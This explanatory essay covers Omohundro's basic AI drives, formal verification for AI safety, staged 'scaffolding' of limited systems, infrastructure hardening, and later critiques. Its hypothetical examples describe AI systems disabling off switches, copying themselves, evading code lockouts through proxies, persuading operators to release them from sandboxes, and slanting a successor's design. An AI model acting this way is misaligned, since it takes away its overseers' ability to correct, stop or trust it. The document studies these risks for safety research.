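# From the Basic AI Drives to Guaranteed Safe AI and Defensive Acceleration

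## The basic AI drives argument and the idea of a formal proof

The basic AI drives are tendencies, such as self-protection and resource gathering, that would help an AI system reach almost any goal. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro named them. He presented the argument in two talks in the autumn of 2007 and in a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), held in Memphis in March 2008. He concluded that a system with a harmless goal can still do serious harm while pursuing it.

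Omohundro later proposed two remedies: proving mathematically that an AI system stays within certain limits, and strengthening the infrastructure that such a system could attack. Ideas similar to both returned in the 2020s in the 2024 framework called guaranteed safe AI, the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, and defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. To follow these proposals, a reader needs to understand the argument about drives and know roughly what it means to prove something about a program.

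### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The last three words matter, because without them the argument becomes a prophecy that every AI will fight its makers. Across the talks and the paper the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A capable AI system pursues a goal, which means that it takes the actions most likely to bring the goal about.
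2. Improving itself makes all its later actions more effective, so a system that can change its own software or hardware has a reason to do it.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, and others can exploit them. A self-improving system has a reason to remove them, and the end point of that process is a system that maximises expected utility.
4. For almost any goal, expected utility is higher if the system keeps running, has more resources and keeps the goal it has.
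5. Such systems will therefore protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals, unless their designers build in something that counteracts this.

The third premise comes from economics. A utility function U gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by the probability P that the system gives it:

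EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundations of this theory in the 1940s. Its central theorem is that an agent must behave as if it maximised such a quantity, or be open to losses that gain it nothing. Omohundro (2009) illustrated the simplest such loss in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his Memphis workshop talk, by imagining someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Each leg of the drive looks like an improvement to the traveller, but after three legs they are back where they started with less petrol.

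Animals and people survive with many such flaws. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because it acts only on situations that occur. A system that can inspect its own design could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, so Omohundro expected the economic model to fit advanced AI better than it fits people.

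Perfect rationality requires too much computation to be achievable. Omohundro gave a formula for the number of computational steps the straightforward method needs in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* and the posts he published with it in February 2013. With S possible inputs, A possible actions and N time steps, the number grows as N × S^N × A^N, which is 10^21 when all three are ten. Real systems can only approximate perfect rationality, but he argued that sufficiently powerful approximations would show the same drives.

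### The chess robot

Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, and that it estimates a 50% chance of being switched off. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 500. Disabling the switch has an expected utility of 990, because it takes time in which the robot could have won ten games. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though nobody programmed it to survive.

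The other drives follow the same pattern, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains each with a single "if" clause about chess. More computing power would improve the robot's chess, and so would money for chess books and tutors, which in the 2013 version leads the robot to break into computers and rob banks. Copies of the robot can play more games than one robot can. If someone tries to make it play checkers as well, it will play less chess, so resisting the change scores higher than accepting it. When Omohundro writes that such a system "wants" something, he relies only on these comparisons, not on the system having feelings.

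A designer can subtract 600 points for disabling the switch, which lowers that option to 390, below the 500 for leaving the switch alone. But the penalty covers only disabling the switch. The robot can still protect most of the 1,000 games by copying its program to a second machine. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on how its goal is written. Omohundro described a robot whose goal is a high number in its internal counter of games won. That robot doesn't need to play chess, since it can increase the counter directly.

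The drive to keep a goal unchanged has exceptions. In the most interesting one, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets its rivals see it to deter them. Omohundro thought such cases too odd to affect the general conclusion.

His claim about architecture is much bolder. The Memphis talk covers systems made from neural nets, theorem provers, genetic algorithms or anything else, on the grounds that all of them face the same pressures. The premises mention only goals, actions and consequences, but they assume a good deal about what a system can do. A chess program that considers only legal moves cannot represent its own off switch, let alone reach it. Whether trained networks have goals in the sense of the first premise is a separate question, and most objections to the argument start there.

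The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this reasoning instrumental convergence. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned part of it into theorems about a simple model agent. They also answered the objection that nobody can predict a superior intelligence. Someone playing against a much stronger chess program can confidently predict that the program will win, even without being able to predict its next move.

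### From accident to adversary

Suppose the designer anticipates this problem and locks the robot out of its own code. Omohundro said in Memphis that a capable system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve", and he described two ways around this one. The robot could build a proxy, a second program that runs the improved code on its behalf. It could also write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and make its changes in that upper layer, leaving its original code unchanged. Giving the robot an aversion to editing itself would fail for the same reason.

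The argument therefore describes an adversary. Most engineering guards against accidents, which do not concentrate on the one spot the designer overlooked. If the premises hold, a system searching for ways to win more chess games would find that spot and use it. A barrier that has held a thousand times gives fair assurance against another accident of the same sort, but much less against an opponent who chooses how to attack.

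Human inspection can miss errors even in short programs. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described about 30 lines of code in a language for parallel programs, in which several parts run at once. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined the code over about six months before anyone noticed a race condition, an error that appears only when the parts run in a particular order. (Two parts of fifteen steps each can interleave in about 155 million orders.) The experience convinced him that people should not be the ones who decide whether code is correct, and he wanted software to come with a proof.

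### What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as described by a model, satisfies a precisely stated property. A very small program is enough to show how it works. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in, uses one that computes the absolute value of a whole number, which is the number without its minus sign. In words, the program is:

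*If n is below zero, return −n. Otherwise return n.*

The specification is a separate statement of what counts as a right answer. The answer, *r*, must be at least zero and must equal either *n* or −*n*.

A tester might run the program on −3, 0 and 7, get 3, 0 and 7, and know that it works for those three numbers. The proof has two cases. If *n* is below zero, the program returns −*n*, which is positive and is one of the two permitted values. If *n* is zero or more, the program returns *n*, which is not negative and is the other permitted value. Every whole number falls into one of these cases, so the program meets its specification for all of them, including those no tester would try.

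The guide also includes a program that looks right but is wrong. It takes *x* and *y* and returns *x* + *y* as "more" and *x* − *y* as "less". The specification requires "less" to be below *x* and "more" to be above it. With 10 and 3, the results are 13 and 7, and every other test with a positive *y* will also pass. Dafny rejects the program because *y* might be negative; if *x* is 10 and *y* is −3, "more" is 7. The programmer can fix this by adding a precondition that *y* must be above zero. Dafny then requires a proof that *y* is positive wherever other code calls the program.

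None of this helps if the specification is poor. If the specification for absolute value had required only that *r* be at least zero, a program that returns 0 for every input would have satisfied it, much as the chess robot satisfies its goal by increasing its counter. The programmer no longer has to get the code right by hand but still has to write a correct specification.

A proof that a program is correct also depends on an accurate model of the machine that runs it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in a binary search program, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. To find the middle of the list, the program added the positions of the two ends and halved the sum. *A Survey of Binary Search* explains that on a very long list, the sum can exceed the largest number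 the machine can store, an error called overflow. Adding half the difference between the positions to the lower one avoids the problem. Bentley's proof was sound for numbers without an upper limit, but most computers limit the size of the numbers they use. Omohundro opened his Stanford talk with another overflow error, which destroyed a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

### Hard to find, easy to check

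Dafny sometimes rejects a correct program because its automatic search for a proof has failed. A failed search is not, by itself, evidence of an error. Checking an existing proof is far easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A small trusted program called a proof checker goes down the list and confirms each step, and the check doesn't depend on why the author chose those lines.

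The choosing is the difficult part. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, describe it as a search through a space that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If every position in the proof allowed just two choices, there would be 2^100 candidates of length 100, or about 10^30. Proving two halves of length 50 separately would cut the number to about 2 × 10^15, but someone would first have to find a good place to split the proof. They contrast this search with checking a proof in Metamath, a system for formal mathematics. The Metamath checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

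A result from July 2026 shows the same imbalance, and a patient reader can check it by hand. The Jacobian conjecture said that if a map is made of polynomials, and a quantity computed from its rates of change, the Jacobian determinant, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then the map has a polynomial inverse and so never sends two points to one place. The conjecture had stood for decades when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. Baez (2026) wrote out the map, which has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Its third coordinate is 2*x* − *x*³*z* − 3*x*²*y*. At one of the three points, (1, −3/2, 13/2), this is 2 − 13/2 + 9/2, which equals 0, as required. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry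 dated the day of the announcement, verified the map with the proof assistant Isabelle.

The main attraction of formal proof for AI safety is that whoever runs the proof checker does not have to trust whoever found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write both the program and its proof, but never the checker. A hostile system could not get a false theorem past a sound checker, however cleverly it searched, but it could still prove that a program meets a badly written specification.

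### Limiting the AI or hardening what it might attack

A safety proof can be about the AI itself or about the systems it might attack. In the example of the robot that robs a bank to pay for chess lessons, the robot's builders could constrain it by proving that its program runs only on one particular computer and shuts down under stated conditions. The bank's engineers could also prove that nobody can get into an account without valid credentials. This second kind of proof is a form of hardening, which means making software, hardware or infrastructure resistant to attack, whoever or whatever the attacker is. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that safety needs both constraints on the AI and hardening, which are easy to confuse because both can use the same mathematics.

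A proven limit on the robot protects every bank from that robot, but not from a rival company's robot or a copy whose limit someone has removed. The hardened bank is safe from all of these robots and from human thieves, but the bank across the street is as exposed as before.

The two also require different knowledge. To prove a limit on an AI system, someone needs a mathematical description of that system, which is hard to provide for a large neural network. Engineers can prove that a login procedure is secure if they can describe the procedure and the moves open to an attacker, without knowing how the attacker thinks.

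Some proposals fall on the border. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, that would run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets set safety rules. The purpose is to constrain AI, but the check is built into the chip, so it doesn't affect an AI that runs on other hardware.

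## Omohundro's proposals: provable limits, staged construction and hardened infrastructure

Omohundro's first remedy for the drives was to choose better goals. In the 2007 and 2008 talks on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he compared AI designers to the founders of the United States and asked which values they should build in. Limits played a small part in these talks. In September 2007 he mentioned goals with a built-in cap on resources, but he expected the pressure to acquire more to remain, and in Memphis he called stopping self-improvement "a hopeless task".

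By the summer of 2011 Omohundro had reversed the order. Engineers would begin with systems they could prove were limited. They would then use those systems to rebuild insecure computers and networks, and to help work out what values later systems should have. The fullest account of the plan is *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, which he released as a preprint and a series of excerpts in February 2013 and published in a journal in July 2014.

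### The one-year chess machine

One of Omohundro's own examples went wrong in a way that shows why good goals alone might not be enough. In March 2008 he told a meeting of the World Transhumanist Association about a chess machine that he had expected to be easy to make harmless. It would run on one particular computer, study for a year, play the world champion and then turn itself off. Its utility function would give a very low score to leaving the computer or staying on past the year.

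The flaw, which Carl Shulman found, is that the machine can never be certain it has done what its goal requires, because the opponent might have been an impostor or the year might not be over. Suppose a game against the real champion is worth 100 points and the machine is 99.9% sure that it has played one. Turning itself off now has an expected utility of 99.9 points. If more checks, and a rematch where necessary, could raise the probability to 99.99%, they are worth making as long as they reduce its utility by less than 0.09 points. Omohundro worried that a sufficiently intelligent machine might use up all the resources within its reach on such checks.

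Omohundro considered fixing this by giving the machine no points if the world differs from its model. That removes the reason to investigate, but it also removes any reason to find out that the model is wrong. The machine scores zero in every world except the expected one, whatever it does, so it does best by acting as if its model were true. Omohundro found this disturbing and had no solution.

A limit in the surrounding program, unlike one that exists only in the machine's goal, need not depend on the machine's beliefs. For example, engineers could run the chess program inside a small loop with a counter set to N, the number of steps in a year. On each pass, the loop subtracts one from the counter and lets the chess program take one step. When the counter reaches zero, the loop cuts the power. Because the counter starts at a whole number and falls by one each time, the loop ends after N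 passes, even if the chess program is uncertain about its opponent. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand how the program plays chess, but it does require that every step finishes and that the program cannot alter the loop or the counter.

### Four limits, and a fifth that closes a gap

*We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) names four limits that early systems should provably obey. In a January 2012 article for the Australian magazine *Issues*, Omohundro had matched three similar limits to the drives they counteract. The hardware limit has no counterpart among those three, but it fits the drive to make copies.

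| Limit | Drive it counteracts | What the chess robot could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on specified hardware | Replication | Copy its program to a second machine |
| Use only specified resources | Resource acquisition | Break into other computers, or rob a bank to pay for chess lessons |
| Shut down reliably in specified conditions | Self-protection | Disable its off switch |
| Limit self-improvement so that these limits persist | Self-improvement | Rewrite itself as a program without limits |

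None of the four directly addresses the drive to keep a goal unchanged, but a robot that reliably shuts down cannot stop its owners from replacing it with one that also plays checkers.

The limit on self-improvement is less strict than the kind Omohundro had called hopeless in Memphis, so it is less of a retreat than it may seem. In the loop example, the chess program can rewrite any part of itself except the loop and the counter, so it can still become much better at chess.

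The robot could still obey all four limits while launching a program that broke them, such as the proxy program Omohundro had described in the same talk. His slides for the 2011 conference on AGI had covered this with a fifth property, which required that any computation the program starts also obey the other limits. He left that property out of the 2013 list.

The risk that an AI will persuade its human operators is harder to remove. The 2012 article limited self-modification by requiring a person to approve each change. Yet in an interview published in July 2011, also on the Self-Aware Systems site, Omohundro had recalled experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI confined to a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Yudkowsky persuaded several people to let him out, even though it cost them real money. Omohundro presented provable limits as a different approach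 from sandboxing, but requiring human approval brings back the same weakness, because no proof about the program covers what its operator might agree to.

As a general fallback, Omohundro suggested that a system should shut itself down whenever conditions around it move outside a narrow permitted range. This suits a research system in a laboratory, but if the system guards a power grid, an attacker who can push one sensor reading out of range can disable it. In 2012 he acknowledged a related drawback, which is that tightly limited systems cannot respond creatively to the unexpected and will be less powerful than systems with more freedom.

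### Why he wanted the system to cooperate

Omohundro thought that engineers could, in principle, impose such limits on any system, whatever its goal. He still didn't want to rely on proof alone, because a theorem is only as reliable as its model, and a system with a reason to escape would look for places where the model is wrong. He cited a then-recent attack in which one virtual machine, a simulated computer, recovered a secret decryption key from another on the same physical computer. The two were apparently separate, but the attack used traces in the processor's instruction cache, a small, fast memory they shared.

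Omohundro therefore wanted the utility function to favour the limits too, so that complying would serve the system's goals. He gave two reasons why this would not be enough without an external proof. A system may value a limit and still fail to find actions that keep it. Its understanding of the limit may also differ from that of its designers, whose definitions an external proof uses. The one-year chess machine, for example, would interpret "a year" and "the champion" according to its own model.

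If the proof and the goal each failed one time in a hundred, and the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 10,000. Real failures are unlikely to be so independent, because designers who overlook something about their system will probably leave it out of both the proof and the goal. The better argument for combining them is that a system with no reason to escape might hit a gap in the proof by accident, but wouldn't try to exploit one. Both arguments assume that designers can choose the goal and write it down, as they can for an agent with an explicit utility function.

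Even a perfect model of the software leaves some physical risk. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, so engineers can prove only that a physical machine is very unlikely to fail. Omohundro pointed to the Univac I, an early computer that did each calculation on two separate arithmetic units and compared the results. If each unit made an independent error once in a million calculations, both would err on the same calculation at most once in a trillion. A hostile system would try to defeat this safeguard by making errors common or making them happen together.

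### Trust from the bottom up

A proof about a program is also worth little if the computer runs a different program. People write source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that the computer runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the UNIX operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how someone could corrupt this translation:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it translates UNIX.
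2. The attacker also makes the compiler add both changes whenever it translates the source code of the compiler itself.
3. The attacker installs this corrupt compiler and puts the original, clean source code back.

Anyone who reads the source code of UNIX or of the compiler will now find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't help, because the corrupt compiler does the translation and produces another corrupt one. Omohundro observed that the backdoor would still be there even if somebody proved the source code of both programs correct.

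Omohundro proposed starting with the proof checker. A checker is short enough that people can write one for whatever computer they have and inspect it themselves, in machine code if necessary, so that they don't have to trust a compiler. The checker can then confirm a proof about the machine code of a particular compiler. Engineers can use that compiler to build an operating system, check a proof about it, and repeat this for each layer up to the limits on an AI system.

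Each level assumes that the levels below it work, so they all ultimately depend on the chip. In 2011 Omohundro noted that designers had not built current hardware for accurate formal modelling. By 2013 he thought that existing technology could probably support precise enough models of pure computation, though systems that act in the physical world would be harder. So manufacturers could perhaps make a suitable chip, even if those on sale were unsuitable. A dishonest manufacturer could also repeat Thompson's trick in the circuits, where no proof about machine code would reveal it.

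### The scaffold

The 2011 slides also contain a problem that Omohundro called a "conundrum". As AI systems become more capable, making them safe takes deeper analysis, and people will probably need AI to do it. He proposed to work in stages, with each system limited enough to be safe and able to help design the next:

- S1 has provable safety properties and runs on the standard hardware of the day. People use it to design better hardware for S2, and to design S2 itself.
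- S2 has fewer limits than S1 but stronger formal guarantees. People use it to improve the earlier designs and to produce S3.
- The process then repeats with S3 and its successors.

S1 would also help design a "global immune system" against harmful technology, a social contract for AI systems, and utility functions that reflect human values.

Omohundro first called this "AI scaffolding" in January 2012, comparing it to the temporary supports used for stone buildings in ancient Greece. By March he was calling it the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy. In the 2013 version he compared it to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete, so builders laid the stones over a wooden form and then removed the form. Early AI systems with strict limits would likewise support the work until people could safely do without those limits.

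Unlike a wooden form, which only holds up the stones of an arch, S1 would help design the system that replaces it, and a mistake in its work could pass to every later stage. Omohundro promised high confidence of safety at each stage, which is weaker than high confidence in the whole sequence. If each of ten stages had an independent 1% chance of a serious undetected flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 10%.

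Systems with fewer limits also need a different kind of proof. The loop around the chess program works because the proof can ignore everything the program does inside it. A less limited system acts in the world, so the proof has to address the effects of its actions. Omohundro expected that even defining good safety constraints for such settings would probably require intelligent systems. S2 therefore needs a much harder proof than S1, and S1 has to help find it.

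### What S1 would have to be able to do

Whether S1 would be dangerous depends on which of its jobs it is doing. If it designs a chip and supplies a proof that the chip matches a formal model, a proof checker can verify the proof, so nobody has to trust S1. A program that only searches for designs and proofs needs no model of people, banks or its own off switch. Like the chess program that considers only legal moves, it has little scope to act on the drives.

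No proof checker can confirm that a utility function S1 designs for later systems captures what people value, because there is no agreed formal statement of those values to check it against. People would have to read S1's proposal and judge it. To produce a good proposal, S1 would need detailed models of how people think, bargain and respond to incentives, and these models would also help it manipulate people.

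The argument about drives also gives S1 a reason to influence S2's design. Suppose that S1's goal differs slightly from the one its designers intended. S2 will have more power and fewer limits, so S1 can expect a higher score if S2 shares its goal, and it can try to slant the design in that direction. This would break none of the four limits, because S1 would still stay on its own hardware, use only its own resources, shut down when told to and leave its own program alone. The fifth property covers only computation that S1 starts, so it would not cover S2, which people would start even though it would act as S1's proxy.

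Omohundro would protect against this by giving S1 a goal that makes it cooperate. But one of S1's jobs is to help find good goals, so the plan is circular unless S1 can be safe with a much simpler goal than its successors need. That may be possible, because "find this proof within this budget, then stop" is far easier to specify than human welfare. Still, the one-year chess machine is a reason not to assume that a simple goal is harmless. The plan looks most plausible if S1 does only work that a proof checker can confirm and people handle the questions about values, although those are the questions Omohundro most wanted help with.

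When an interviewer asked in July 2011 how he would use a multibillion-dollar budget to bring about AGI rapidly, Omohundro replied that speed was the wrong first goal and that he would fund a roadmap for introducing such systems safely. Such patience is difficult in the arms races he later described in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, a set of slides from October 2014 (Omohundro, 2014). These races, in war, computer security, business and investment, reward whoever acts faster, so a developer may not wait for S1 to finish its proofs. One slide quotes a 2010 US Air Force report on the advantage of autonomous systems over opponents limited to human speeds of planning and decision.

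### Hardening: three accidents and an attacker

For protection against systems that somebody else has built, Omohundro turned to the infrastructure. Omohundro (2013), in *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable*, used three software failures that had already opened his Stanford talk in 2007:

- **Ariane 5, 1996.** The overflow that destroyed the rocket came from converting a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, which can be no larger than 32,767.
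- **Panama City, 2000.** Software at a cancer institute miscalculated radiation doses for 28 patients. At least eight died from the error, and prosecutors charged the physicians with murder.
- **The north-eastern United States and Canada, 2003.** A race condition in the alarm software of a power company contributed to a blackout that affected 50 million people and cost $6 billion.

All three were accidents, and they are good evidence that ordinary methods of writing software let fatal errors through, even when lives depend on it. Omohundro's 2007 example of a deliberate attack was the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had taken over between one million and 100 million computers. When researchers probed the infected machines, the network responded by knocking the researchers off the internet, sometimes for days.

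Omohundro expected autonomous systems to find security holes that human attackers would miss, and to do more damage as robots and biotechnology spread. In 2013 he thought most computer systems were still separate from physical infrastructure, but the examples of a rocket, a radiotherapy clinic and a power grid suggest that this separation had already disappeared in some of the places where it mattered most.

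In the July 2011 interview, Omohundro named better infrastructure as one of the first tasks for early safe AI. By October 2014 he had a long list of things that people should be able to trust, including computation, communication, identity, voting, energy flows, manufacturing, money and contracts. For money and contracts, he looked to blockchains and the self-enforcing programs called smart contracts.

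Omohundro thought such defences could hold against a superintelligence because mathematics, physics and cryptography limit it too. He argued that the visible universe could have performed at most about 10^122 operations, so even as one quantum computer it could not search 500 bits. That is true if the computer tries keys one at a time, since a 500-bit key has about 3 × 10^150 possible values. But Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of that number of steps, or roughly 10^75. By that count, the claim fails for 500 bits but holds for 1,000, where the square root is above 10^150.

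Even with this correction, lengthening a key still adds very little to the defender's work while multiplying the attacker's enormously. Greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker who can do no better than search for the key, but it helps a great deal if the attacker can avoid the search by exploiting a programming error or talking an employee into giving up the key.

### Stopping a system that already exists

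Hardening protects possible targets but leaves the harmful system running. In *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, Omohundro (2013) argued that such systems would be easy to make once designs for powerful autonomous systems are widely available, because a small change to the utility function would be enough. He sorted harmful systems into seven classes, from "sloppy" systems, whose designers meant well but made mistakes, to "sadoprolific" ones, which gain utility by creating as many other systems as possible and thwarting their goals.

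Omohundro described three ways to stop a harmful system: prevent its creation, detect and stop it soon after its release, or fight it after it has gained significant resources. He compared such a system to a forest fire, which is fairly easy to put out when small but may be impossible to contain later.

Force might be the only option by then, since the worst classes of system have no positive goals to bargain over. However, Omohundro reported Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a destructive system unsure of surviving might agree to merge with its opponent. The merged system would pursue the opponent's goals inside a protected zone and destruction everywhere else. Each side would need proof that the other was not cheating during the merger, and everyone outside the zone would be worse off.

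The outcome of a fight depends on resources, mainly matter and usable energy. According to Omohundro, an attacker with a large enough multiple of its opponent's resources can win by sending a superior force against each small part of the opponent. If the multiple is smaller, the weaker side may be able to resist for a long time. Omohundro expected systems under threat to harden themselves and store redundant copies of their data in many places. In a conflict, they would also try to increase the resources an opponent needs to observe and predict their behaviour.

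This is reassuring if the weaker side is a peaceful community. It is bad news if the weaker side is a harmful system that others are trying to remove. They then need the large multiple themselves, and Omohundro offered no estimate of it, saying only that it would be important to know. Some arithmetic shows why. Call the multiple *m*, and let *f* be the share of all resources that the harmful system controls. Everyone else together has 1 − *f*, so they can win only if:

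1 − *f* ≥ *m* × *f*, which means *f* ≤ 1/(1 + *m*)

If *m* is 9, the enforcers must act before the harmful system controls a tenth of all resources, and if *m* is 99, before it controls a hundredth. Omohundro thought safe systems would be at a further disadvantage because their limits make them less aggressive and less efficient. If the limits halved the enforcers' effectiveness, a multiple of 9 would become 18, and the threshold would fall from 10% to about 5%.

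The speed of growth may matter more than the multiple *m*. A system that started with a millionth of all resources and doubled its share every day would reach 1% after about 13 days and 10% after about 17. Even a very large error in the estimate of *m* would then change the deadline by only a few days, and stopping the system would depend mostly on noticing it early. If growth were slow, the value of *m* could decide the outcome.

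Strong enforcers might not have to fight. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI's aggression depends on what it expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict, so poor odds of winning also weaken its motive to attack. Omohundro similarly concluded in 2013 that peaceful negotiation is much more likely to succeed when the systems that enforce the social contract could win a war. Neither argument gives much reason to expect restraint from a system that values destruction for its own sake.

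### The immune system and its price

In an interview published in April 2011, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked Omohundro about an "AI Nanny", a roughly human-level AI that would watch everything people do and prevent disasters. Omohundro agreed that the world would need "a kind of 'global immune system'" against accidental or deliberate harm from technologies such as biotechnology and nanotechnology. The difficulty was making it strong enough to protect people without it becoming a threat itself. He hoped that formal verification would make that possible.

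He was wary of a single controlling system, because mistakes in its design might quickly become irreversible. He preferred an ecosystem of many systems, each free to act within a cap on the matter and energy it could use, though he recognised that small systems could form a coalition and overthrow the arrangement. This preference is hard to satisfy because enforcers need many times the resources of any system they might have to stop. If each enforcer has a cap, they can reach that multiple only by acting together. The immune system would then itself be a powerful coalition, and the rest of the ecosystem would need some way to restrain it.

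Stopping harmful systems early, preferably before anyone deploys them, also requires knowing what people are building and running. Omohundro conceded in 2013 that this pointed to "pervasive surveillance", which society would have to balance against freedom. He had already asked an audience in November 2007 how to reconcile accountability and safety with the desire for privacy.

In 2013, Omohundro suggested that intelligent systems could look only for precisely specified kinds of dangerous behaviour while provably keeping everything else private. The 2014 slides list some of the cryptographic tools for this, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. For example, the owner of a data centre might prove to an inspector that every program on its machines satisfies a public safety rule, without letting the inspector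 see the programs.

This works best for a rule that a computer can test exactly, such as a limit on which machines a program may use. "Preparing a biological weapon" is much harder to define. A monitor with a narrow definition misses anything its designers didn't foresee, and one with a broad definition raises false alarms. There were about a billion personal computers when Omohundro was writing, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would have exposed 100,000 owners to investigation.

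The promise of privacy also depends on the list of forbidden behaviour. If a government added political organising to the list, the system would report it, keep everything else private, and still behave as its proof guaranteed. Omohundro expected early AI systems to help people compare forms of government and law, but he left open who would control the list.

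## What deep learning changed about the attacker and about proof

The designers of Omohundro's chess robot wrote down its utility function, but a deep neural network has no such function to read. It is a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the constants in them, called weights, by adjusting them little by little until the outputs score well.

Deep learning makes Omohundro's argument for expecting an attacker less certain, because the argument starts from a goal and nobody has written one down. It also makes proving things about the AI itself much harder, because the code that engineers write no longer determines what the system does.

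### Resources in a universe of bits

*AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with the drives, and a strong one, that it very likely would. It finds that his paper gives strong evidence for the weak claim. Most of the dispute is about the strong one.

The formal support comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who illustrate their theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1.

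Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 0 0 0. It has no preferences about a second region, where people live, which starts as 1 0 1. If it leaves the people alone, it can score at most 1, by burning one of its own bits to flip another. If it burns all three of their bits, it can flip all three of its own and score 3.

The theorems generalise this example. If resources from a region allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, and collecting them yields at least as much as it uses, then every optimal plan collects some. A little concern for the people doesn't change this. In the example, taking bits from their region gains the agent 2 points, so it will still take them if the state of that region matters to it by less than 2. An agent that cares more might turn the people's bits into 1s, even if they preferred 1 0 1.

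Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI would take the Earth's resources even if space had richer ones, unless collecting them used more resources than it yielded. They are replying to some critics who had suggested that such an AI would find so much energy in space that it would ignore the Earth.

Their agent always finds the best plan and stands outside the world it acts on, and they acknowledge both limits. Because nobody can switch off an agent outside the world, the model can represent self-protection only crudely, so the theorems support the drive to acquire resources much better than the drive to self-protection.

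### An agent with random desires

The agent in the Bit Universe also cares only about the final state of the bits, so it cannot dislike the work of collecting them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to such assumptions. An agent that loves calculating digits of π might prefer not to stop to take anyone's resources. Gallow therefore lets the agent care about everything, including its own actions, and draws its desires at random, giving each complete way the world could go a value independently of the others.

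In a one-off choice between two options, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, so it has a 50% chance of preferring to seize a data centre rather than leave it alone. Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail.

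Choices with several steps produce some biases. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change its desires and then certainly choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes: *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. If their values are independent draws from the same distribution, each has a 1/3 chance of being the best. Two of the three involve keeping the old desires, so the agent keeps them with probability 2/3.

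Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. If there are ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game, the agent's favourite is a later prize nine times in ten, so it usually waits on the first day. This resembles a drive to survive, but it can also lead the agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias favours roulette because only roulette can lead to another choice.

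Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false, but accepts that goal preservation is its most plausible part. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that part too in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The two positions are compatible, because keeping a goal can be the better choice in most cases without being required.

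Gallow's result assumes that desires are drawn at random, which is the weak point in applying it to deep learning. Developers train networks to complete tasks that people care about, and money, computing power and time are useful for many of those tasks. If training produces anything like desires, they may therefore favour acquiring resources more often than random ones would, or less often if the training rewards accepting correction. Gallow sets aside the effect of training and ends by calling for empirical work on what desires future AI systems will have, if they have any.

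### Systems without a written goal

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, raised an objection that comes closer to deep learning. He argued that the drives belong to one kind of design, which reasons with logical statements and maximises an explicit expected utility. His alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements, often with no clear meaning of their own, adjust to each other until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints. The system's motives would depend on context in the same way, so one badly written formula could not control its behaviour. He noted that the world's roughly seven billion people were general intelligences of this second kind, and that none of the logical kind existed.

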